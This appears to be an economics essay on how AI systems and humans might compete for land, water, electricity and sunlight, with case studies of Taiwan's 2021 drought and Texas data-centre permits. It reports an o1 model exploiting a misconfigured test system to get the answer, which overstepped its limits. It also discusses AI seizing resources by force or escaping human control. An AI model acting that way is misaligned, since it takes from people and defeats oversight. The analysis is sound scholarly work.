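Whether a machine passes the test depends on its ratio of productivity to upkeep, so halving the electricity it needs has the same effect as doubling the work it does.

Suppose machine productivity is 6. The frontier now rises before it falls.

| Machines | Humans | Output | Wage per person | Land income going to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
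| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | all |
| 40 | 160 | 200 | 0.25 | all, plus 20 from owning machines |
| 120 | 180 | 300 | 0.17 | all |
| 240 | 160 | 400 | 0.13 | 70% |
| 400 | 100 | 500 | 0.10 | 36% |
| 600 | 0 | 600 | – | none |

Up to 120 machines, each new machine adds more than it absorbs, and humans can live on the surplus. Beyond 120, each new machine absorbs more than it adds, and humans have to give up the difference. With 400 machines, the economy supports 100 humans, the same number as with no machines. High productivity therefore makes machines beneficial to humans only while there are few enough of them.

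Humans could also benefit through higher consumption rather than a larger population. If the human population stayed at 100, about 133 machines would let each person consume 1.67 units instead of 1.

The last row describes an economy that works without people. Korinek uses this case to reject the idea that an economy needs human demand, since machines could buy everything that other machines produce.

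### Command of the land

The model doesn't predict which point on the frontier an economy will reach, because that depends on who receives the income from land, as the last two columns of the table show. With 120 machines and 180 humans, the workers of both kinds together earn 150 units and landowners earn another 150. Each machine earns 1 unit, exactly its upkeep. Each person also needs 1 unit but earns only a sixth of that by working. The human population survives because it owns the land, which raises its total income from 30 to 180 units. Korinek interprets this point as either humans owning the machines or the machines being free but "broke".

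Without the land income, a person would need a wage six times as high as a machine needs to maintain itself. Machines could then multiply until wages were too low to support humans, much as the consumer with the lower R* excludes its competitor when both depend on a single resource.

Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, considers two ways machines could gain control of resources. Under existing property rights, they might start with some assets, earn more than humans because they are more productive, and save more because they are more patient. A company run largely by software could do this without any change in who can legally own property. Outside property rights, machines could extract resources through superior intelligence or force. His example is a computer virus, which uses other people's computers without paying for them.

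In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2017) models the second route as a "jungle economy", in which the stronger can take everything from the weaker. An AI stronger than every human takes all the resources if more resources always help it achieve its goal. If its goal requires only a limited amount, some remain for humans.

Korinek regards large technology companies as early examples of artificially intelligent agents, because they absorb a lot of resources while their shareholders have limited control over them. This stretches the concept considerably. Such a company still pays wages and dividends to people, so its spending on data centres doesn't show that machines have gained control of anything.

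### Different goods made from the same land

In Korinek's model, humans and machines can compete even when they consume entirely different goods. The one-good version may seem to assume competition, since both populations live on the same output. The general version allows many goods, and the two populations still compete if their goods require a common input, such as land, fresh water or energy.

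Suppose a hectare of farmland feeds ten people, who each pay 300 a year for their food. Leaving aside other costs, the hectare earns 3,000 a year. A company then offers 5,000 a year to use the land to power AI systems. A farmer will keep growing food there only if it earns as much, so the price of food must rise to 500 per person. Someone who earns 300 a year can no longer afford it, even though the AI systems don't consume any food.

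Korinek first described the race between the two populations in a 2017 working paper. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) explains how it might unfold. At first, AI mostly needs inputs that people hardly use directly, such as silicon, so humanity as a whole gains from cheaper goods and from trade, although some workers lose income. As AI systems multiply, they raise the prices of land and energy. The technology for turning electricity and silicon into more computing power keeps improving, while the human body's needs barely change, so humans lose the race unless someone intervenes.

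In this account, the human population could decline without starvation, because people might have fewer children if they can't afford the space and education they want for them. This is more plausible for rich countries than the model's mechanical link between income and population, but it also weakens that link. Birth rates have fallen in many countries as incomes rose, so a falling population would not by itself mean that machines were outbidding people.

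### Does comparative advantage protect humans?

An obvious objection is that humans and machines could trade. According to the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in a day a person can do 1 repair or write 1 unit of software, while a machine can do 10 repairs or write 100 units. To do one repair, the machine gives up 10 units of software, while the person gives up only 1. If the person trades each repair for 5 units of software, both gain.

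The principle doesn't guarantee that the person's share will be enough to live on. The person in the example can eat if a day's food costs as much as 4 units of software. If demand for land raises that price to 20 units, the person still gains from trading but can't survive on the proceeds. Korinek's model allows such gains from trade, yet human wages in it can fall towards zero. In the numerical example, machines reduce the wage from half of subsistence to a sixth of it, while the economy as a whole supports 80 more people.

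Korinek and Stiglitz add that if the market wage falls below the cost of living, employers may not hire people even at that wage, because workers who can't feed themselves properly can't remain productive.

Korinek's historical example is the horse. Horses and humans lived in what he calls mutual symbiosis for centuries, until tractors replaced horses on farms and the US horse population collapsed. He cites the economist Wassily Leontief, who predicted in 1983 that human labour would lose importance in the same way. A horse could still pull a cart after tractors arrived, but the work was often worth less than the horse's feed.

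The comparison with horses is limited because horses never owned land, and some humans do. Someone who owns enough land to live on can refuse any trade that would leave them worse off, so as long as others respect their property, trade with machines cannot hurt them. Someone who lives on wages lacks this protection. The objection from comparative advantage therefore holds only for humans who own enough of the scarce inputs.

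Korinek (2018), in *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity*, reports that when machines can replace workers completely but no factor is in fixed supply, output can grow without limit and workers are not necessarily hurt. If a factor such as land is fixed, its owners eventually receive all the gains and workers lose. Korinek and Stiglitz accept that advanced AI might remove one resource limit after another, but their argument requires only that some limit be tight enough for long enough to price people out.

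### Three exceptions and three policies

Korinek finds that if machine productivity keeps growing, the human wage and the human population both fall towards zero, with three exceptions. Humans persist if they keep all the income from the scarce factors, if machines have no use for the factors that go into human goods, or if machines need something that only human labour can provide.

The first exception holds even when human labour is almost worthless. If machine productivity in the example rises from 6 to 26, the highest possible human population rises from 180 to 676. Wages then cover only 1/26 of what people need, and land provides the rest.

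Korinek's three policies are meant to secure such an outcome. One is a regular subsistence income for everyone, which has to keep pace with prices. In the farmland example, a payment of 500 buys a year's food at first, but if the company's offer rises to 8,000, the same food costs 800. A land tax could fund this income. Korinek points out that such a tax doesn't distort the economy, since it doesn't reduce the amount of land. With 240 machines and 160 humans, a 70% tax on land income would support the humans even if they owned no land.

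Another policy is to reserve resources for humans. People would hold land and permanent rights to a certain amount of energy, and the law would forbid them to sell either to AI systems. The ten people who eat from the hectare could then keep eating from it, however much the company offered for the land. Korinek and Stiglitz want the ban because people may be less patient than AI systems, which could also afford to pay more. But the ban would also stop owners from selling when the price would support them better than the land does.

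The third policy is to steer technological progress. In the model, this could mean developing machines that use inputs people don't need, or tools that make human labour more valuable. Holding back machine productivity would be a poor substitute, because machines below the example's productivity threshold of 2 compete with humans, while more productive ones can benefit them. Korinek and Stiglitz also doubt that anyone could reliably stop AI progress.

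The analysis so far treats humans as a single owner. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats AI as labour in production but as capital in ownership, so the income from AI goes to its owners. If a few people own the machines and the land, everyone else faces much the same prices and wages as if the machines owned themselves and the land. Many people can therefore be below subsistence even when the average human income is above it.

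The policies also require the more powerful party to respect the rules. Korinek and Stiglitz think humans might keep control of AI systems that are only slightly more intelligent than humans, for instance by threatening to switch them off. If the gap were much larger, they suggest, humans would be like a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults.

### Machines that make copies of themselves

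Ownership may not be enough even if machines never break the rules. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which humans own all the firms and all the electricity, and can unplug any machine. The electricity supply is fixed. A machine's software determines how its output is split between consumer goods and new machines, onto which the software copies itself.

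Suppose, for illustration, that H machines sharing 100 units of electricity produce 400H/(H + 100) units of output. The best arrangement for humans is 100 machines that produce 200 units. Each machine makes one copy to replace itself and one unit of consumer goods. At the other extreme, 300 machines use the same electricity to make 300 copies and no consumer goods.

Now a copying error creates a machine that makes 1.01 copies of itself and slightly fewer consumer goods. If buyers can read its software perfectly, they can refuse to pay for its copies, and firms have no reason to give it enough electricity to multiply. If buyers can't tell machines apart, its descendants grow by 1% per generation. Machines that make still more copies eventually displace them, and this process repeats until human consumption reaches zero.

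Ely and Szentes's main result covers the intermediate case, where buyers see a noisy signal of how many copies a machine made. They prove that zero consumption is still the only stable outcome, however accurate the signal is, because small deviations are hard to detect and therefore spread. For example, suppose the signal can be wrong by up to 0.1, with larger errors becoming steadily rarer, and buyers destroy all of a machine's copies if its signal is above 1.1. A machine that makes 1.05 copies triggers the rule 12.5% of the time, so its line shrinks by about 8% per generation. A machine that makes 1.01 copies triggers it only 0.5% of the time, so its line grows by about 0.5% per generation.

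The proof shows that the deviation spreads but not how fast. In this example, the deviant line doubles in about 140 generations. If the maximum error were 0.01, the fastest doubling under the same kind of rule would take about 14,000 generations, which might give people time to notice and respond. The proof also depends on large errors being rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the machine making 1.01 copies would trigger the rule 5% of the time, and its line would shrink by about 4%.

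Two other assumptions matter as much. The first is that machines install their own software on whatever they build, whereas the buyer of a chip today usually chooses what to run on it. The second is that nobody acts on behalf of consumers as a group. Each firm in the model responds to prices, so no one cuts off the machines' electricity when consumer goods start to disappear, though in reality a government could. The model therefore gives a reason to monitor what automated production is for, but it is weak evidence that human ownership would fail.

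Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, consider whether selection could instead favour machines that help humans. In their model, an AI system that helps humans reproduces less in normal times. But systems that share software and infrastructure can fail together, and humans may choose to restore the ones that have helped them, so helping works as insurance against such failures.

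The insurance is worthwhile only if humans can tell which systems have helped and the systems can't easily restore themselves. Both conditions can weaken. AI systems may learn to recover on their own, or become so numerous that human help is spread too thin. Checking which systems deserve restoring takes effort but benefits everyone, so people have an incentive to leave it to others. Even when selection favours some help, that help may be too little to keep the human population from declining. In the model, the decline stops short of extinction if AI systems can't restore themselves at all, because fewer humans make fewer repairs and the AI population shrinks too.

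## Water and electricity shared by farms, households, chip factories and data centres

In Korinek's model, humans and machines can compete even when they consume different goods, provided that those goods require a common scarce input. Humans need food and drinking water and machines need electricity and chips, but growing food and making chips both take water. During a drought in Taiwan in 2020 and 2021, rice fields, households and chip factories were all short of the same water.

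### Rice fields and chip factories in Taiwan

No typhoon made landfall in Taiwan in 2020, for the first time since 1964, and the reservoirs that typhoons normally refill ran low. The government cut off water to farms first. On October 14, the Water Resources Agency announced that it would stop irrigating some 19,000 hectares (Chen 2020, *Taiwan cutting water supply for irrigation on some rice farms*). In November, the Ministry of Economic Affairs, which oversees the water agency and is also responsible for industry, announced the same for 18,000 hectares on the Chianan Plain (Chen 2020, *Taiwan rice on irrigation restriction due to drought*).

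The ban for the first rice crop of 2021 eventually covered 74,000 hectares. That was 24% of Taiwan's irrigated farmland and 46% of the area that had grown the first rice crop a year earlier, according to Lin and Syngle's report for the US Department of Agriculture, *Taiwan Drought Results in Rice Area Reduction and Crop Loss* (2021).

Because the rice was already forming grain in October, the government paid farmers compensation of NT$140,000 (about US$5,050) per hectare. For the 2021 crop, which nobody had planted yet, it paid NT$93,000 per hectare to farmers who grew green manure or certain other crops, and NT$82,000 to most of the rest. The 2021 payments totalled more than NT$7 billion (about US$250 million).

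Other users faced milder limits. By March 2021, the authorities had cut industrial water use by up to 11% and residential use by up to 20%, according to Taiwan Today's *WRA vows to fight drought, stabilize water supply* (2021). Some areas had no water two days a week. Two science parks in Taichung, one of which houses a large factory owned by the chipmaker TSMC, lost 15% of their supply, but China Water Risk's *Can TSMC & Taiwan Manage Water To Save Global Electronics?* reports that TSMC expected no effect on production. The company trucked in extra water. "TSMC and those semiconductor guys, they don't feel any of this at all," a rice grower in Hsinchu said in an article published by The Japan Times (2021).

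His complaint was fair about who lost out, but the factories use too little water to explain the whole ban. Lin and Syngle put average annual use at 11.3 billion tonnes for irrigation, 3.2 billion for households and 1.6 billion for all of industry. The 74,000 hectares are the land that depends on reservoirs, which supply 10% of irrigation water, so this land uses about 1.13 billion tonnes a year, or 15,300 tonnes per hectare. An average chip factory uses about 20,000 tonnes a day, according to Fortune (2021), or 7.3 million a year, which is as much as 480 hectares of this farmland. It would take 155 such factories to use as much water as all 74,000 hectares. Households use twice as much water as industry, so they were probably the main beneficiaries across the island, though this may not hold in a chip-making centre such as Hsinchu.

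On the same figures, a chipmaker could easily outbid a rice farmer. Paying farmers to leave 480 hectares fallow for two crops, at NT$93,000 per hectare each time, would cost NT$89 million, or about US$3.2 million, a year. In 2020, TSMC spent NT$2.8 billion on buying and running equipment to save and recycle water, according to figures in the Taipei Times (2021). Lin and Syngle report that the drought started a debate about whether Taiwan's water is too cheap and whether irrigation is the best use of it. If users had to bid for water, the outcome would resemble Korinek's example of a company that outbids farmers for a hectare of land. In 2021, however, officials decided who got the water and compensated those who lost out.

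Nobody was at risk of hunger, because in mid-May 2021 Taiwan held enough rice for seven and a half months, and the legal minimum was three. AI was a minor factor, since most of the chips made at that time went into phones, computers and cars.

### The inputs to food, water, electricity and chips

Fresh water is one of several upstream inputs, meaning the land, sunlight, water, energy and minerals used to make food, electricity or chips. The table lists the main inputs for each product.

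| Product | Land | Fresh water | Energy | Minerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | cropland, pasture | irrigation, livestock, processing | fertiliser, machinery, refrigeration, cooking | phosphate, potash |
| Drinking water | reservoirs, catchments | the water itself | pumping, treatment, desalination | metals for pipes, salt for chlorine |
| Electricity | solar and wind farms, dams, mines | steam, cooling, hydropower | sunlight, wind, fuels | copper, silicon, uranium, lithium |
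| Chips | factories, mines | rinsing, cooling | purifying silicon, running machines and clean rooms | silicon, copper, helium |

The UN Food and Agriculture Organization estimated in 2011 that the food system uses about 95 exajoules of energy a year, or 30% of the world's consumption, counting everything from fertiliser to cooking. That is more than 50 times the electricity that data centres used in 2025. So higher energy prices raise the cost of food even where no solar farm or data centre takes farmland.

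Power stations that boil water also need water to condense the steam. In median estimates by the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, an efficient gas-fired plant with cooling towers evaporates about 0.75 litres per kilowatt-hour, and coal and nuclear plants about 2.5. Solar panels need about 0.1 litres, mostly for cleaning. A one-gigawatt gas plant of this kind, running all year, would evaporate 6.6 million tonnes of water, nearly as much as an average chip factory uses. Water shortages can also reduce the electricity supply directly. Interconnected Disaster Risks' *Taiwan drought* describes how low water in 2021 forced outages at hydroelectric plants, which affected industry and consumers.

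Chip factories rinse each silicon wafer many times as they build up its circuits in layers. China Water Risk reports that TSMC used 59.3 litres of water per wafer for each layer in 2019, after holding steady at 47, although it recycled 87% of the water from its manufacturing processes.

These users overlap least in the minerals they need. Advanced chip production needs helium, which currently has no substitute. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the 2026 conflict in the Middle East disrupted its exports, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) (2026) reports that the disruption hit chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea especially hard. But farms hardly need helium, and chip factories use very little of the phosphate and potash that go into fertiliser. There is still some overlap, because one common type of lithium battery also contains phosphate.

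### How much electricity and water data centres use

According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Use by AI-focused data centres, which house many specialised chips for training and running AI models, grew by 50%. The IEA projects that these AI-focused centres will use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025, so they must have used less than about 155 TWh in 2025.

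| | 2025 | 2030, projected |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 485 TWh | 950 TWh |
| AI-focused data centres | under 155 TWh | about 465 TWh |
| AI-focused share of the total | under a third | about half |
| Data centres' share of world electricity demand | 1.5% | about 3% |

AI therefore used perhaps 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025. The figure is approximate because some AI models run in ordinary data centres, and AI-focused ones can do other work. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, raises the 2030 projection slightly to 1,000 TWh and attributes about three-quarters of the increase to AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

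These totals grew even though the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. The IEA calculates that if simple AI text queries replaced all conventional internet searches, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But generating video, or having an AI system work through a task in many steps, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query, and both uses are becoming more common.

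Data centres can make up a large share of local electricity demand, or of its growth, even where their share of world demand is small. The IEA expects data centres to account for almost half of the growth in US electricity demand to 2030, and more than half in Japan. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, planned data centres would need far more power than the grids can currently deliver at their peak.

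Figures for water are older and less certain. The IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that the world's data centres consume about 560 billion litres of water a year, including the water used to generate their electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres consumed 66 billion litres on site in 2023 and used 176 TWh of electricity, or about 0.4 litres of water per kilowatt-hour.

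Data centres worldwide consume 0.56 billion tonnes of water, whereas Taiwan's farms alone receive 11.3 billion tonnes for irrigation. The comparison somewhat understates data centres' effect on water supplies, because part of the irrigation water drains back into rivers, while most of the water data centres consume evaporates. Still, their water use is a problem mainly where water is already scarce.

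### The pause in Texas

Texas has been one of those places in 2026, and the dispute there has been about power as well as water. The state has its own electricity grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). In December 2024, large new users, about three-quarters of them data centres, had asked to connect 63 gigawatts (GW) of demand. The IEA reports that these requests rose to 130 GW by April 2025 and more than 230 GW by January 2026. By August they had reached 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres. The grid's record demand, set on July 22, 2026, is 91 GW (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*).

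On June 10, Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to protect households from the cost of this expansion. *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) quotes him as saying that data centres must not drain water that communities need. On August 3, he ordered that no data-centre project proceed until regulators had audited all those seeking a connection (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). Each project had to report how much electricity and water it would use, where the water would come from, how it would cool its machines and whether it would generate its own power.

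In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits. The agency resumed in November, after ERCOT finished collecting information. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that by then Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that one of the first permits after the pause went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre. Local activists said this and other projects would use up water and raise energy bills.

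The dispute was unresolved in early December. ERCOT had received answers from 95% of the projects in the audit and planned to present its findings on December 17. It had also asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers, but only six had said they were open to it, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

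The 474 GW overstates the conflict, because developers won't build everything they have requested. It's hard to estimate how much water Texan households stand to lose without the audit's results. Even so, local opponents blocked or delayed 20 projects across the US, worth $98 billion, in the second quarter of 2025, according to a Data Center Watch count cited by the IEA.

### One person's food and one AI server

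To put humans and AI systems into a resource diagram, we need their consumption vectors, the proportions in which they use the resources. The following estimate uses round annual figures to compare one person's food with one solar-powered AI server.

The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland and 8 billion people, or 0.2 hectares per person. Farms withdraw about 2,800 billion tonnes of fresh water a year from rivers, lakes and wells, or 350 tonnes per person. This excludes rain that falls on fields, because it comes with the land. The 95 exajoules used by the food system come to about 3,800 kilowatt-hours (kWh) for each of the 7 billion people alive in 2011.

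- water to land: 350 / 0.2 = 1,750 tonnes per hectare
- energy to land: 3,800 / 0.2 = 19,000 kWh per hectare

Suppose the server contains eight AI processors and draws 10 kilowatts on average, including its share of the cooling. It uses 87,600 kWh over the 8,760 hours in a year. If one megawatt of solar panels occupies 2 hectares and produces 20% of its maximum output on average, it yields 1,752,000 kWh a year, or 876,000 kWh per hectare, so the server needs 0.1 hectares of panels. Cooling takes 35 tonnes of water a year at 0.4 litres per kWh, the US average from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

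- water to land: 35 / 0.1 = 350 tonnes per hectare
- energy to land: 87,600 / 0.1 = 876,000 kWh per hectare

Making the chips adds little to the server's water use. If a wafer has 80 layers and each takes 59.3 litres, making it takes about 4,700 litres. If the wafer yields 40 working processors, the eight in the server account for about 950 litres, or 190 litres a year over five years. Even ten times as much, to allow for memory and other chips, would be about 2,000 litres a year. A chip factory uses a lot of water in one place because it makes chips for a great many machines.

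| | One person's food | One AI server on solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 0.2 hectares | 0.1 hectares |
| Fresh water | 350 tonnes | 35 tonnes |
| Energy | 3,800 kWh | 87,600 kWh |
| Water per hectare | 1,750 tonnes | 350 tonnes |
| Energy per hectare | 19,000 kWh | 876,000 kWh |

On these numbers, food uses five times as much water per hectare as the server, but this comparison is sensitive to the assumptions. Including the world's 3.2 billion hectares of pasture raises the land needed for one person's food to 0.6 hectares and lowers food's water use to about 580 tonnes per hectare. A server in a hot place might use 2 litres of cooling water per kWh, which would raise its water use to about 1,750 tonnes per hectare. With a sealed cooling system, it would use almost no water.

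The difference in energy per hectare is much larger, about 46-fold, but it is less informative than it looks because the server's land is used only to supply its energy. The server's ratio is therefore the output of a hectare of solar panels. If solar panels also supplied the food system's energy, one person's share would take 43 square metres, adding about 2% to the cropland. Land and energy would then be largely the same resource. Tilman's diagram requires two resources that don't affect each other's supply, so land and fresh water would be a better pair of axes, at least where the water doesn't come from desalination.

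At its present size, AI would need little land even if it ran entirely on solar power. Producing 155 TWh would take about 177,000 hectares, which is roughly 2.4 times the rice land Taiwan stopped irrigating in 2021 and about 0.01% of the world's cropland.

### Whether more supply would end the conflict

One objection is that people can increase the supply of water and electricity. During the drought, Taiwan's water agency announced plans to add 1.06 million tonnes a day over four years, according to Argus Media's *Taiwan looks to secure water supply amid chip growth*. This would be enough for 53 average chip factories. By the end of 2024, TSMC was using more than 67,000 tonnes of reclaimed water a day, about as much as three such factories need. Data-centre developers have become major buyers of renewable power, and many now plan to generate their own. The IEA adds that new demand can lower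 prices where a grid has spare capacity, because more customers share its fixed costs.

This reply is right that the total isn't fixed, but expanding it takes years, and until then users have to divide what there is. The IEA gives waiting times of two to three years for transformers, around five for gas turbines and up to ten for a grid connection in many places. A new chip factory takes about two years to start production.

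Expanding supply also gives the most help to users who can pay for it. Desalinating seawater takes about 3.5 kWh per tonne. At 10 US cents per kWh, the electricity to desalinate all the water an average chip factory uses would cost $2.6 million a year, which the factory can easily afford. One rice crop on a hectare of Taiwan's reservoir-fed land takes about 7,600 tonnes, assuming the year's two crops use equal amounts of water. The electricity to desalinate that much would cost about $2,700, or four-fifths of the US$3,354 that the government paid farmers not to grow the crop. More desalination would therefore secure water for chipmakers but leave farmers dependent on rain.

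More supply of one resource can even harm a consumer that needs another. In the worked example with consumers A and B, adding resource 2 supported more of A, which then used up the resource 1 that B needed. Similarly, if new power stations allow more data centres to open in a dry region, both may take more of its water. Solar panels and sealed cooling would add little to water use, but US plans rely heavily on gas. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports the IEA's finding that, as of August 2026, developers were planning about 180 GW of new gas-fired plants linked to US data centres.

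### Whether AI is the competitor

One could also accept that water and electricity are shared but deny that AI is competing for them, because people pay for the AI systems that use the electricity. The IEA notes that major AI companies reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier. On this view, the conflict in Texas is between residents and the customers and owners of data centres, many of whom live elsewhere, just as the conflict in Taiwan was between rice farmers and people who wanted phones and cars.

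This seems right as a description of the present. Cattle are numerous and eat grain grown on land that could feed people directly, but farmers would stop breeding them if people stopped buying beef and milk. AI servers likewise take land, water and power from other uses, and companies would switch most of them off if nobody paid for their output. In both Taiwan and Texas, public officials also decided whose supply to restrict, and in Texas voters could replace the official responsible.

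Farms, households, chip factories and data centres draw on the same water and electricity, whoever the customers are. A farmer without irrigation loses the same crop whether the water is used to serve a phone buyer or a machine acting for itself. Who owns and controls AI systems still matters, because it determines whether people can stop the machines from multiplying when their growth no longer benefits people. If AI systems earned their own income and spent it on electricity and chips, a fall in human demand would no longer be enough to reduce their numbers.

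## Sunlight and land: would AI leave the Earth's surface to humans?

In the farmland example, a company that wanted a hectare to power AI systems could outbid the farmer who grew food on it. But AI systems don't need farmland in particular. A solar panel collects more energy in a desert than in a rice field, and more still in orbit. Some writers therefore expect the competition for land to be temporary, because AI would move to where sunlight is most plentiful and leave most of the Earth's surface to humans. Others expect AI to take both the sunlight in space and the sunlight that reaches Earth.

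### The case for separation

The chemist Ugo Bardi starts from competitive exclusion in *The Limits to AIs* (2026), an essay that credits Anthropic's AI model Claude as a co-writer. Bardi treats AI models as replicators because developers copy and adapt the models that perform well and discard the rest. This is a form of selection even if no model wants anything. AI systems and humans can both use sunlight for energy, AI through solar panels and humans through crops. Bardi considers AI the more efficient competitor, so he thinks humans risk being "paneled out".

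Bardi expects them to escape this through something like a treeline. Trees usually outcompete grass for light by growing taller and shading it, but above a certain altitude trees can't grow and grass has the light to itself. He expects a similar line between AI and humans. Solar panels work best on flat, dry, sunny land, which mostly means deserts, where few people have ever lived. They do worse in rainforests, in monsoon regions and above about 60° latitude. He estimates that 30% to 40% of ice-free land is bad for solar power but decent for humans.

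Stronger sunlight in space would then draw AI away from much of the rest. A panel in space, at Earth's distance from the Sun, continuously receives about 1,360 watts per square metre. That is about seven times the average at good sites on Earth, which is about 200 after night, clouds and other losses. Bardi puts the practical advantage at ten to fifteen times, though he gives no calculation for the higher figure.

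He doesn't expect AI to leave Earth completely, because chips and panels need minerals. Geological processes have concentrated many of these in ores on Earth, and lifting them into space takes a lot of energy. AI might get silicon and aluminium from the Moon and iron and nickel from asteroids, but still mine scarcer elements on Earth and keep some solar farms near the equator. Humans would have the temperate and polar regions. Even in this hopeful account, there would be fewer humans, and they would recycle metal from the ruins of earlier cities because AI would have mined the remaining ore.

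*Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion through economics. It predicts that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would mostly want things that humans have no use for, trade with them less and less, and move to orbit, the deep ocean or asteroids. People would go back to trading with one another, and to their descendants it might seem as if superintelligence "never happened". According to the post, the greatest danger lies in forcing AI to remain part of the human economy, where it would have to compete for the resources humans use.

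The post gives little reason to think that a superintelligence would want different resources. It gives them invented names such as "hyperwaffles", on the grounds that humans couldn't understand the real ones. But making a hyperwaffle would presumably take energy and matter, which humans need too.

The author also argues that Earth isn't worth fighting over, because it holds only 0.0003% of the solar system's mass. That figure is correct but misleading, since the Sun accounts for more than 99.8% of the total. Earth makes up about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets and has roughly 2,500 times the mass of the asteroid belt.

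### Earth's share of the Sun's output

Earth's share of sunlight is far smaller than its share of rock. Imagine a sphere around the Sun whose radius d is Earth's distance, 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres. All the Sun's light passes through this sphere, which has an area of 4πd². Earth, with a radius r of 6.4 × 10⁶ metres, intercepts the light falling on a disc of area πr². Its share is therefore

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

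or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. At 1,360 watts per square metre, Earth receives about 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts, while the Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶.

People who expect separation infer from such numbers that an AI with access to the solar system would have no reason to bother with Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, draws the opposite conclusion. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, forming a Dyson sphere. To keep Earth alive, the AI would have to leave a gap in the sphere and give up 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give you $77, but that doesn't mean he will, and in the same way, an AI that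 could easily spare Earth's sunlight might not do so.

Yudkowsky argues that humans could pay an AI for their sunlight only if the AI had no cheaper source of what they offered, and that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee this.

He uses the analogy only to address the claim that an AI with no concern for humans would leave them alone because the solar system is large. He adds that if the AI did care, the solar system wouldn't need to be large. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

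That figure covers only the energy human bodies use. If people grow their food on today's 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, and each square metre receives 200 watts, the crops need about 3,200 terawatts of sunlight, or 4,000 times as much. This is still only about 2% of the sunlight Earth intercepts.

Yudkowsky is right that Earth's small share of sunlight doesn't give an AI a motive to spare it. Even a weak motive might be enough, though, because an AI would eventually give up little by doing so.

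### Whether expansion would stop

An AI content with a few solar farms would never need to decide what to do with Earth's sunlight, so Yudkowsky has to explain why at least one AI would keep expanding. His simplest reason is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that went to live in the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel, the company would consider it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped building AIs, a competitor would continue.

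Yudkowsky also argues that training AI to solve hard problems makes it persistent. In a 2024 test of hacking skills, OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program that had failed to start. It found a misconfigured part of the test system, started a new copy of the program, and had that copy print the answer. Yudkowsky adds that even an AI with modest aims might build a more ambitious successor, because that can be an easy way to achieve its aims.

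The o1 example shows persistence at an assigned task, which is different from seeking ever more resources. The commercial argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on any particular AI's character. If systems differ in how much they expand, the ones that expand most will end up using most of the resources. But this assumes that nobody can restrain all of them, and Yudkowsky himself mentions an international treaty to shut down the development of superintelligence as a way to avoid this outcome.

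Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, has stated an equally strong view. In *Bounty for Evidence on Some of Palisade Research's Beliefs*, benwr and Ladish (2024) offered payments for evidence for and against 21 of the organisation's beliefs. One was that any sufficiently advanced agents will "monopolize all energy sources", including solar, fossil and geothermal energy, and leave none for others.

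A reader called Milan W published an objection. First, even a superintelligence would face physical limits and opportunity costs, so it might find it easier to get energy from orbit and minerals from asteroids than to take what humans use. Humans don't fight ants for their resources. Second, the AI might care slightly about humans, much as most people in rich countries want wild chimpanzees to survive. Milan W imagines an AI that takes everything within reach except Earth.

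The first part of the objection is weaker than the second. Milan W says only that AI may leave human energy sources alone "at least for a while", and people do destroy ants' nests when they want to build on the land. If expansion never stops, the easier sources eventually run out. Separation then lasts only if the AI has some reason to spare Earth.

### The cost of leaving Earth

Sunlight in space protects farmland only if it is cheap enough to use. Suppose electricity from orbit costs a company one cent per kilowatt-hour more than electricity from a solar farm, excluding the cost of land. By the estimate in the previous section, a hectare of panels produces 876,000 kilowatt-hours a year. The company would save $8,760 a year by using the hectare instead of orbit, so it would pay up to that amount a year for the land.

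A farmer who earns $3,000 a year from a hectare can keep it only if electricity from orbit costs at most about a third of a cent more per kilowatt-hour than electricity from solar panels on that land. Cheap access to space would therefore limit what AI companies would pay for land, which supports Bardi's argument. The limit would be lower still wherever companies could use deserts instead.

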